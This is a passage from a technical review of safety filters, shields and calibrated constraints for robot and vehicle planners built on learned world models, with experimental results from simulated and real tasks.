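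Suppose one plan leads to margins of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.9, and another to 0.4 at each of three steps. The first has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.2, but the safety critic values it at −0.3 and the second at 0.4, because a good later step cannot cancel a violation. A good step can't cancel a violation in SafeDreamer or SPOWL either, but their budgets allow some violations.

To make the critic's training converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version:

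$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z), \; \max_a V\big(F(z, a)\big)\Big\}$$

Discounting weakens the rule slightly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a current margin of 1 and a value of −0.05 for the best next state, $V(z)$ is 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055. So the critic would give a positive value to a state from which failure is certain. A discount factor closer to 1 makes this error smaller. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the critic averages over them, so the value can be positive despite a small chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that designers could use the worst of several predictions instead.

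The critic and the safety policy learn together from rollouts in the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause more accidents while they learn. The recordings used to train the world model must still include some failures, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict.

### The switching rule

At each step, the task controller proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$, and the safety critic evaluates it. The robot then executes

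$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{the proposed action} & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1}) > \epsilon \\ \text{the safety policy's action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.3, the task controller keeps control if its action leads to a value of 0.5 and loses it at 0.2, regardless of the task score. A threshold of 0 would be enough in theory, but to allow for errors and delays, Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for a simulated arm and 0.3 for a real one.

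Engineers call this a least-restrictive filter, because it doesn't change the task controller's actions until the robot is close to a state it can't recover from. But it intervenes late and then steers away from danger as hard as it can, without regard for the task. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes smoother filters that change the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

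### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. They could calculate exactly which states were safe, so they could check the critic's accuracy. The critic, which received camera images and the car's heading, misclassified 2.4 per cent of states and wrongly classified only 0.3 per cent as safe. The safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, compared with 246 for a policy that received the car's exact state.

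They then trained another world model on recordings in which the car never turned right. The resulting critic classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That mistake made the filter overcautious, but gaps in the data can also make a filter overconfident.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one example, the critic gave a negative value from step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

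The task controller was a reactive policy whose reward already included a penalty for knocking over a block. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which uses the same world model and classifier but estimates the risk of a violation under a policy that tries to minimise that risk. They ran each version 50 times.

| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
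|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a penalty term | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

SQRL was very sensitive to its limit, and the stricter setting stopped the robot from finishing most runs. The latent safety filter reduced violations without this drop in completed runs, but it still allowed 10 violations in 50 runs. That is only four fewer than with SQRL's looser setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

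#### The bag of sweets

In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag safely, and in 150 a person spilled some Skittles.

They trained one reactive policy on unsafe demonstrations, in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and only one sweet fell out in 3 of those. A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one sweet in one run both with and without the filter, which suggests the filter did not interfere with a competent controller. The filter also stopped a person from jerking the bag upwards by remote control.

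The filter still worked on Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and have contents that move differently. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the bags in the training data, and that the world model predicted they would behave the same way.

### Dangers the sensors do not show

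A safety critic cannot respond to something missing from the latent state. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with two cooking tasks in which an ordinary camera did not capture the important quantity.

#### Hot wax

In the first task, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The wax sometimes melted visibly, but the camera could not measure its temperature. Kim and colleagues trained one filter on camera images alone and another that also received infrared images. Over 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it 85 per cent of the time.

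The camera-only filter often intervened, but its safety policy left the pan on the hotplate. In one example, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the camera shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The camera-only safety policy learned to keep the vehicle in the zone, where it overheated but no failure appeared in the latent state.

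Kim and colleagues also measured how much each kind of image reduces uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. A simple classifier using ordinary images was still right 87 per cent of the time, mainly because most of the recordings were safe. A designer who looked only at accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that an ordinary camera was good enough.

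The remedy was to train the world model to reconstruct the infrared image as well. The model still received only camera images, so the robot needed no infrared camera after training. With this change, the robot lifted the pan in 100 per cent of trials, up from 15 per cent.

The safety policy learned how to intervene from the extra signal, but the critic couldn't determine when to intervene, because the camera images contained no more information than before. The new filter intervened earlier than the one with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures. Lifting the pan too early does no harm in this task, but intervening too early could ruin others.

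#### A bottle that might be full

In the second task, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera could show a spill once it happened, but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues used a simpler filter, which predicts the probability of a spill over the next 16 actions and holds the arm still if that probability is too high. With a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

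They then set each filter's threshold from recorded spills, aiming to miss about 12 per cent of them. With these thresholds, both filters let the robot spill a full bottle in 14 per cent of trials. The camera-only filter had to stop the robot whenever the predicted probability reached 2 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the filter with touch. A stricter threshold can make up for a missing sensor, but the robot then also refuses most safe actions. The camera-only filter let it tip an empty bottle, which was harmless, in only 18 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for the filter with touch.

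### AnySafe: forbidden outcomes given as images

Nakamura and colleagues' filter guards against one kind of failure, so each new rule requires a new critic. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained a single filter that takes the rule as an image. A user shows the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets in one corner of a table, and the filter keeps the robot away from states that resemble the picture.

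The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_c$. The margin is now the similarity between the robot's state and $z_c$, with the sign reversed, so it falls as the two become more alike. The critic follows the same recursion with $z_c$ as an extra input:

$$V(z; z_c) = \min\Big\{\ell(z; z_c), \; \max_a V\big(F(z, a); z_c\big)\Big\}$$

During training, the researchers picked random images from the recordings and treated each as the forbidden outcome, so the critic learned to handle many rules at once. They set the threshold for "too similar" from labelled pairs of images, and users can change it later without retraining the critic.

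Similarity between raw latent states was a poor guide to safety, because two images can look alike for reasons that don't affect it. So the researchers trained a small network, the projector, to bring out the relevant features, such as where objects are. In a simulated driving task, the safety policy avoided the forbidden area from 92 per cent of safe starting states with the projector and 84 per cent without it. A filter trained for just one forbidden area achieved 91 per cent, so the flexibility did not clearly reduce performance.

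When a real robot arm swept sweets across a table, objects came too close to the forbidden region in under 2 per cent of recorded states. The researchers also trained three ordinary filters, each for a different fixed region. When the forbidden region lay between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the three ordinary filters did.

AnySafe adapts only to images of situations covered by the world model's training data. A user could forbid a new spot on the table, but a picture of broken glass might have no useful effect if the training recordings contained no glass. The projector also limits which rules can work. In the sweeping task, it was trained on the positions of objects, so it would probably treat a picture meant to forbid damaging an object as a rule about the object's position. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the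 approach to rules given in words.

### Detecting when the world model is wrong

Errors in a world model can mislead a safety filter trained in it. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), unfamiliar actions can lead the model to predict transitions that would never happen, and the safety policy can exploit these predictions and overestimate its own safety. Search has the same weakness, but here it affects the component meant to catch the planner's errors.

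One response is to treat unfamiliar states as failures. UNISafe, a filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), compares the predictions of several networks and intervenes if they differ too much or if the safety value is low. *Modeling Latent Disturbances* adds a similar penalty for uncertainty and represents prediction errors as a disturbance that shifts the predicted next state. ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts the switching threshold when the safety critic's estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next.

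Cao and Bansal (2026) found in *When World Models Lie* that both UNISafe's and ACoFi's warning signals can stay low when the world model is wrong. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks had all learned from the same recordings, so they agreed on a wrong prediction. ACoFi's critic had learned in the wrong world model, so its estimates were consistent with each other but not with the car's real motion. The car hit the obstacle with either filter.

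Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the next real observation:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$$

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius $q$ around the next predicted state, then finds the lowest safety value within that radius. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.15. If recent errors are small, the lowest value nearby might be 0.35, and the task controller keeps control. If recent errors are large, the filter searches a wider area, may find a state with a value of 0.1, and hands control to the safety policy. In the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

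The researchers also tested UNISafe and the other filters in 480 runs on a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded throws, some of which had missed, and the filters had to prevent the misses. All the filters prevented many of them under normal conditions. When the researchers fed the world model delayed images, UNISafe prevented twice as many misses as the next best filter. It also did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, a movement unlike those in training. In a more complex simulated task, however, it classed so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

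Cao and Bansal's filter can only react to a prediction error after it has occurred. If the error occurs in a slippery zone some distance before an obstacle, the filter has time to respond, but it would get no warning if the first error occurred at the collision itself. The filter can also miss a hazard that the encoder leaves out of the latent state, because the predicted and observed states can match closely while the robot heads towards that hazard.

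### How separate the filter is

A latent safety filter has an advantage over a penalty in the planner's score because it has its own critic and makes the final decision on each action. If the filter recognises a danger, the planner can't override it. Designers can also add the filter to a controller without retraining either. The Skittles filter, for example, worked with two policies and a person.

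The filter may not recognise a danger, because in the standard design it would use the same encoder and world model as the planner. If search has found an action that looks good only because the model mispredicts its outcome, the filter receives the same wrong prediction. It has some protection, because it predicts only one step from a fresh observation. But its critic also learned from that model's rollouts, and neither the filter nor the planner can detect a hazard that the encoder has dropped.

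In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the effect of sharing an encoder. A planner used CEM and a JEPA world model to steer a ball through a simulated maze containing a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The filter was a classifier that checked each proposed action and braked if it predicted contact with a wall or the block.

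The researchers compared three versions of the filter. The first used the planner's latent state. The second used a latent state from a world model trained to predict both the next state and the safety labels. The third had its own, much smaller encoder, trained only on the safety labels. They used the same planner each time and set every filter to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

A test with 600 pairs of scenes checked whether each latent state encoded the block's position. The scenes in a pair differed only in where the block was, which made the proposed action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent state distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs. After safety labels were added to the world model's training, it distinguished them in 10 per cent of pairs. The filter that used the separate encoder did so in 86 per cent.

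| Filter's input | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in wall contact | Runs ending in block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

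The first two columns come from recorded random actions, and the others from runs with the planner. The filter on the planner's latent state met its overall target of 2 per cent but still accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. Most hazards involved walls, and the filter could predict those from the ball's position, so its overall rate stayed low despite its errors with the block. It had few block contacts in the planner runs, probably because it stopped the ball so often. With the filter that used a separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, though more runs ended in wall contact than with the other two filters.

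The comparison covers only one maze and one world model, and in the planner runs the separate encoder was paired with a different classifier, which refused 19.4 per cent of safe actions. The result on the scene pairs is too large for these details to explain. It also supports the earlier concern about H-JEPA, that an encoder trained for prediction can discard the information a safety rule depends on.

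The filter has its own encoder but uses the same camera as the planner, so it isn't fully independent and could not have detected the hot wax from ordinary images either. Mootz and colleagues also set their thresholds using random actions. A planner may instead favour actions whose danger the filter underestimates, so the 2 per cent rate need not hold once a planner is in control.

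## JEPA-Shield: a penalty and a shield compared on the same world model

The tests of latent safety filters included only one penalty term, in the reward of a reactive policy, so they can't show whether a planner is safer with a separate check than with a penalty in its score. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same world model, in simulated tasks where a vehicle has to park using images from an overhead camera. Its check is a shield, a safety filter that accepts a plan only if a safe backup manoeuvre remains available. The vehicle broke a safety rule in 87 of 288 episodes with the penalty and in none with the shield.

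### Predicting positions and mapping unsafe space

The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the parking area. A vehicle with a trailer must also not jackknife, which happens when the trailer folds against the tractor pulling it. These rules concern positions and angles, but the world model, LeWorldModel, predicts only latent states. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on 12,000 to 13,000 recorded episodes per setting, froze it, and then added two networks that recover the physical quantities.

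The first network, a motion predictor, takes a rollout and its actions and predicts where the vehicle will be and which way it will face, in steps of 0.2 seconds. It learned from the true positions, which the simulator supplies.

The second network maps unsafe space from the current camera image. It gives each point a probability of being unsafe, and the planner treats every point at 0.5 or above as blocked. Training penalised missed hazards more heavily than false alarms. The network makes one map per planning cycle, and the planner uses it for all candidate plans. Because the map comes from a real image, only the vehicle's own movement depends on the world model's predictions.

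### Conformal margins

A plan that clears a wall by 10 centimetres is not safe if the predicted position may be wrong by 30. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues set the margins with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose error margins that cover the true value at a chosen rate. They took 1,000 recorded drives that the networks had not trained on, predicted each one, and gave it a score for its worst error:

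$$R = \max_{h,\,d} \; \frac{\lvert \text{true value} - \text{predicted value} \rvert_{h,d}}{\sigma_{h,d}}$$

Here $h$ is the time step, $d$ is one of the position coordinates or angles, and $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error in the training data for that $h$ and $d$. A score of 0.8 means the drive's worst error was 80 per cent of the largest corresponding error in training. Dividing by $\sigma_{h,d}$ puts metres and degrees on the same scale, and stops the large errors late in a rollout from hiding earlier ones.

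The researchers allowed an error rate of 5 per cent. The method then sorts the 1,000 scores and takes the one in position

$$\lceil (1000 + 1) \times 0.95 \rceil = \lceil 950.95 \rceil = 951$$

This score, $\hat q$, is at least as high as 951 of the 1,000 calibration scores. If a new drive comes from the same source as the calibration drives, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks. The chance that it is no higher than $\hat q$ is therefore at least 951 in 1,001, or just over 95 per cent.

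The margin for each time step and coordinate is $\hat q \, \sigma_{h,d}$. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.6, and the largest sideways error in training was 0.1 metres after one second and 0.5 metres after four. The margins are then 6 centimetres and 30 centimetres. Each score records the worst error of a whole drive, so the margins cover all the time steps of a drive together. With a separate 95 per cent margin for each of 24 steps, the misses could fall in different drives, so many drives could contain one.

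The planner then checks every position within the margins. This matters most for the trailer, because a 5-degree error in the heading of a 5-metre trailer puts its far end about 44 centimetres from its predicted position, even when the vehicle is moving almost straight.

### The shield

The backup manoeuvre is to stop. For each candidate plan, the shield works as follows.

1. It starts with a plan that only stops. If even this plan fails the safety check, the planner reports a failure.
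2. It takes the first 0.2 seconds of the candidate plan and adds a stop. The result passes if every position within the margins obeys the rules and the vehicle ends up stationary in a safe place.
3. It adds the next 0.2 seconds of the candidate, again followed by a stop, and repeats the check.
4. At the first failure, it goes back to the last version that passed.

The shield keeps as many of the plan's first steps as it can while still being able to stop safely. If a safe stop is possible after nine steps but not after ten, the shield returns the first nine steps followed by a stop.

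A filter based on a safety critic has to learn which states allow an escape, while the shield only has to simulate one escape that the designer already knows. Both the shield and the filter that Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used for the bottle of rice are forms of model-predictive shielding, but Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy assume that the fallback is safe, while JEPA-Shield also checks the fallback.

#### Why the final plan needs another check

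The planner searches much as MPPI does. With a trailer, it averages 640 action sequences in each of six rounds. The shield repairs every sequence before the planner averages them, so the search wastes no samples on unsafe plans.

An average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one plan passes a pillar on the left and another on the right, their average may run into it. The shield therefore also checks the final averaged plan. The vehicle executes the first 0.2 seconds of the result, takes a new image and plans again, using the stop from the old plan as its first backup.

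### Results in three parking settings

The three settings were a car in simple geometric scenes, a tractor with a trailer in simple geometric scenes, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. Each had 96 episodes, half forward parking and half reverse, in situations absent from the training data. An episode counted as a success if the vehicle broke no rule and finished within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of its goal.

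For each latent state in a rollout, the planner with the penalty used a network to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle. It gave a plan a large penalty if the predicted distance fell below zero.

| Setting | Penalty: parked | Penalty: unsafe | JEPA-Shield: parked | JEPA-Shield: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
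| Car, photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

The vehicle parked far more often with the shield than with the penalty, so the shield did not make it safe by making it overly cautious. In one trailer episode, the vehicle jackknifed after 5.7 seconds with the penalty. With JEPA-Shield, it reversed, pulled forward and parked after 25.4 seconds.

#### Removing only the shield

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield, because JEPA-Shield also has a motion predictor and a map, while the planner with the penalty relies on a single predicted distance. A cleaner comparison is between JEPA-Shield and a version with the same two networks and planning objective but no shield.

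| Setting | Parked, no shield | Parked, shield without margins | Parked, full JEPA-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 75.0% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Tractor and trailer | 60.4% | 72.9% | 82.3% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 84.4% | 97.9% | 99.0% |

JEPA-Shield parked successfully more often than the penalty method in every setting, and more than half of that lead remained without the shield. Positions and a map evidently help the planner find its way much better than a single distance does.

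They did far less for safety. With the trailer, the version without a shield broke a rule in 34.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 41.7 per cent for the planner with the penalty. Adding the shield cut the number of unsafe episodes from 33 to 0. Some became successes, which rose from 58 to 79, and the others became safe failures, in which the vehicle broke no rule but didn't park. Safe failures rose from 5 to 17.

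It is less clear what the shield replaced. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues state that the version without the shield keeps the planning objective, but they don't list the penalty terms in that objective. They give all penalty-based safety terms in the study the same weight. If the objective includes such a term, the 34.4 per cent is the result for a penalty based on good predictions. Otherwise, it is the result with no safety rule, and only the planner with the predicted distance tests a penalty. Kim has released the trained networks, controller settings and parking scenarios in *JEPA-Shield runtime assets*, so other researchers could settle this and try other weights.

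When Kim, Yuceel and colleagues removed the shield's margins and checked only the predicted positions, unsafe episodes returned in both geometric settings. The vehicle also parked less often, although the difference within each setting is small enough to be due to chance. Wider margins rule out some good plans, but they can also keep an episode from ending in a collision.

#### A penalty with a perfect model

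JEPA-Shield takes its shield from *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025), in which Kim, Majd and colleagues planned parking manoeuvres among 36 obstacles. They used exact equations of motion, so a wrong prediction could not cause an accident. In 100 trials per vehicle, a high penalty on unsafe states still produced unsafe plans in 36 per cent of trials with a trailer, and in 19 per cent in a version where the driver controls acceleration instead of controlling speed directly. With the shield there were no unsafe plans, and success rose from 64 to 100 per cent in the first case and from 81 to 98 per cent in the second.

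A penalty can therefore fail for reasons other than prediction errors. It only ranks plans, so if the search finds no safe plan, or if averaging makes a safe plan unsafe, the planner still returns an unsafe plan. In these cases, the shield returns a command to stop. Both methods succeeded in all 100 trials for a car without a trailer.

These results do not show that every penalty would fail. Kim, Majd and colleagues tuned the planner's cost weights on the car and reused them for the trailers. A penalty might have worked better with a planner tuned for trailers. The shield worked without further tuning, which is a practical advantage.

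#### Comparison with reactive policies

The parking study also tested two reactive policies. Diffusion Policy, which learned from successful expert drives, parked in 9.4 per cent of car episodes, none of the trailer episodes and 30.2 per cent of the photorealistic ones. The other policy was a fine-tuned version of GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA with 3 billion parameters. It parked the car in every episode repeated from its training data but in only 15.6 per cent of new situations, and it broke a rule in 77.1 per cent of them. With the trailer, its success rate fell from 58.3 per cent on training episodes to 3.1 per cent on new ones.

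Planning without the shield did much better than either policy, but the policies use different networks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone. Planning also needed a good way to score plans. LeWorldModel's usual planner, which scores them by latent distance to a goal image, never parked in the two geometric settings. In a separate test, it reached nearly all goals about 1 metre away, about a third of those at 2.4 metres and at most 21 per cent of those at 4 metres.

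### What no violations in 288 episodes can establish

If the true rate of unsafe episodes were $p$, the chance of seeing none in 288 independent episodes would be $(1-p)^{288}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 1 per cent, so 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. For the 96 episodes of a single setting, the bound is about 3 per cent.

The results show that the shield beat the penalty, under which 30 per cent of episodes were unsafe, but they do not show that the system is safe for a car park. If 1 per cent of episodes were unsafe, a car that parked twice a day would break a rule about seven times a year. The bounds also apply only to situations like those in the test.

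### What the guarantee assumes

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues prove that a plan from JEPA-Shield obeys the rules with a probability of at least 95 per cent, but the proof covers only a single plan carried out without replanning, and the vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds. At that rate, the successful 25.4-second trailer episode would contain about 127 plans. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving its margins, the chance that none did would be about 0.15 per cent. The results are better than the proof guarantees, partly because leaving a margin rarely means hitting something and because the vehicle corrects its course with each new image.

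The proof also covers only the end of each 0.2-second step. The vehicles move at up to 1.5 metres per second, so they can travel 30 centimetres between checks.

The calibration drives are another weak point. They contain the recorded actions of experts and controllers, while the planner considers 3,840 trailer plans per cycle and picks or averages those with the lowest cost. The 95 per cent figure applies to a plan that resembles the calibration drives, but search tends to find plans with unusually large errors, as Liu and colleagues measured in their maze. The proof assumes that the final plan is not one of these.

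Conditions can also change after calibration, for example when rain makes the ground slippery. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a planner that uses a generative model to produce synthetic data for the conditions it observes, and calculates its margins from that data. It then enlarges the margins to allow for differences between the synthetic data and reality. The method kept its plans safe under several kinds of change, but only in a simulator.

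The margins cover errors in the vehicle's predicted motion but not errors in the map. If the map misses a post, the shield will approve a plan that drives into it. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues assume that the map errs only on the side of caution, and leave its calibration to other work. They also assume that obstacles stay where they are, so the shield does not account for a pedestrian walking behind the car.

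Wider margins also cannot make up for a quantity missing from the latent state, such as the temperature of the hot wax. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy explain that in classical control, an engineer who can't measure a temperature can still list it as a variable and track how uncertain it is. A learned latent state may contain no estimate of the temperature to put a margin around.

All 288 episodes took place in simulation, where the vehicle reaches each commanded speed instantly and so needs no braking distance. A real vehicle needs a longer backup manoeuvre, which takes more time to check. In Kim, Majd and colleagues' tests, the shield added almost nothing to the planning time for a trailer that could stop instantly, but raised it from 0.58 to 1.63 seconds for one that had to brake.

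### SLS²: calibrated errors inside the optimisation

A planner can apply a safety rule without using a penalty or a separate module. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, built a planner called SLS² whose optimisation problem includes the safety rule as a hard constraint, with margins for the errors of the learned models. The planner looks for the best plan that meets the constraint, so no other component has to repair or replace its choice.

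The world model is a modified LeWorldModel with very small latent states, which have 5 to 12 numbers in the safety tests. The planner also uses the change in the latent state since the previous image, which indicates how fast things are moving. A classifier trained on labelled images gives each latent state $z$ a safety score $c(z)$ that should be positive if the state satisfies the rule.

SLS² calibrates both learned parts. For the classifier, it takes held-out images that break the rule and finds a threshold $\eta$ that nearly all of their scores fall below. For the world model, it measures one-step prediction errors and uses them to build a region around each predicted state that should contain the true one. To cover a whole plan, it divides the allowed error rate by the number of steps. If the allowed rate is 10 per cent and the plan has ten steps, each region must contain the true state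 99 per cent of the time. JEPA-Shield doesn't need this division because it scores whole drives.

Errors from successive steps add up, so the set of states the robot might reach widens along the plan. Control engineers call this set a tube. SLS² limits its growth with system level synthesis, a method that plans the actions together with the corrections the robot will make if it drifts off course. At each step $k$, the plan must satisfy

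$$c(z_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k$$

where $\tau_k$ is the most that the accumulated errors could lower the score by that step. If $\eta$ is 0.2 and $\tau_k$ grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the required score rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A path that passes close to an obstacle early in the plan may be acceptable, while the same clearance later is not.

A second constraint keeps the tube within a region that contains 90 per cent of the calibration states. This is meant to stop the search from reaching unfamiliar states, where the world model's errors may be larger than they were on the calibration data.

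#### Results against a filter and a penalty

Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, each with 35 pairs of starts and goals. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must not fold back on itself. In Cube, a robot carries a cube and must keep its gripper below 9 centimetres. In Rope, two arms move a rope over an obstacle shaped like a speed bump. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the rule, then the percentage that also reached the goal.

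| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 100 / 89 |
| Hard constraint without error tubes | 100 / 97 | 31 / 28 | 69 / 61 |
| Filter with a safety critic | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 |
| Penalty for leaving familiar safe states | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 57 |
| No safety rule | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 |

The second row shows that a hard constraint is not enough by itself. That planner used the same classifier, threshold $\eta$ and limit on unfamiliar states as SLS², but treated the world model's predictions as exact. On Cube it broke the rule in more than two-thirds of runs. Removing the limit on unfamiliar states as well made it slightly less safe on Cube and slightly safer on Rope, so the tubes seem to account for most of SLS²'s advantage. On Cube, the tubes lengthened each planning step only from 0.35 to 0.36 seconds.

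The results for the filter and the penalty are weaker evidence. Nath and colleagues built both baselines themselves from earlier methods. The filter follows Nakamura and colleagues' design, and on Rope its critic failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. The penalty raises the cost of plans that stray from safe states in the training data instead of directly penalizing violations of the rule, so it is a poor test of an ordinary safety penalty.

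SLS² contains a more relevant test. Before each optimisation, a sampling search finds a rough plan for the optimiser to follow, and on Reacher and Cube this search penalises plans that break the rule. The planner without tubes starts from the same kind of search, so on Cube it had both a penalty and a hard constraint, but it was still usually unsafe. On Rope, this penalty had zero weight, and SLS² avoided the obstacle in all 35 runs.

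#### Limits of SLS²

Even if a task had no violations in its 35 runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its violation rate would be about 8 per cent. On Rope, the allowed error was 40 per cent, so the theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the result the robot achieved. Nath and colleagues describe the calibration data as held out, but they say in their appendix that it comes from the same expert recordings used to train the models. If the calibration and training sets overlap, the measured errors will be too small, which will make the tubes too small as well.

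SLS² also relies more on the latent state than JEPA-Shield does. It classifies predicted latent states, whereas JEPA-Shield compares predicted positions with a map made from a real image. The underlying planner has moved a rope using a real pair of robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

On Cube and Rope, the constraint covers ten steps, or half a second. Unlike JEPA-Shield, the optimisation does not require the robot to be able to stop safely at the end of that time. A plan can therefore obey the rule for the full half-second and still leave the robot unable to avoid breaking it afterwards.

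## Road vehicles: scored trajectories and independent safety checks

Only the vehicle moved in the parking tests, but on a road a planner also has to predict what other people will do. WoTE, a research planner for cars, puts its safety rules in the score it uses to choose a trajectory. Waymo and NVIDIA, whose software drives cars on public roads, both describe a separate check on what the learned driver proposes.

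### WoTE: predicting the scene for each trajectory

*End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) introduced WoTE, a planner whose world model predicts a bird's-eye view of the scene. This takes much less computation than predicting camera images.

1. A network combines camera images with lidar (distances measured by laser) into a latent state arranged as a grid, as if seen from above.
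2. The planner takes 256 typical trajectories, which the researchers found by grouping similar human drives, and a second network adjusts each one to the scene.
3. For each trajectory, the world model predicts the latent state two seconds ahead, and from that the state four seconds ahead.
4. A reward network uses the current and predicted states to estimate how closely the trajectory resembles an expert's driving. It also estimates five scores for collisions, staying on the road surface, time to collision, comfort and progress.
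5. The planner combines these six numbers and picks the trajectory with the highest result.

WoTE scores its candidates once, without refining them over repeated rounds the way CEM does. The whole cycle takes about 19 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

A recorded drive shows only what happened on the trajectory the car took. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore ran the typical trajectories through a traffic simulator, which produced a map of each resulting scene and scored it by fixed rules. They trained WoTE to predict both the maps and the scores.

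#### Results with and without the world model

The researchers tested WoTE on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives that emphasizes difficult scenes. They compared three versions after the same shortened training. Scores in every column are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Version | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road surface | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, no scoring | 96.4 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
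| Scores trajectories from the current state | 97.1 | 92.9 | 83.2 |
| Scores trajectories from predicted states | 98.0 | 94.7 | 85.6 |

Scoring several trajectories added 2.2 points, and predicting their outcomes added another 2.4. The total was only 84.0 when the world model predicted the state four seconds ahead directly, with no intermediate prediction. A single distant prediction can miss what happens in between, as in HWM's upper level.

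After full training, WoTE scored 88.3 in the paper's results table, though the text gives 87.1. TransFuser, the reactive policy it builds on, scored 84.0, and DRAMA, the best reactive policy in the comparison, scored 85.5. Hydra-MDP, which scores 8,192 trajectories without predicting their outcomes, reached 86.5. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8. Planning with a world model therefore helped, but reactive policies were only a few points behind.

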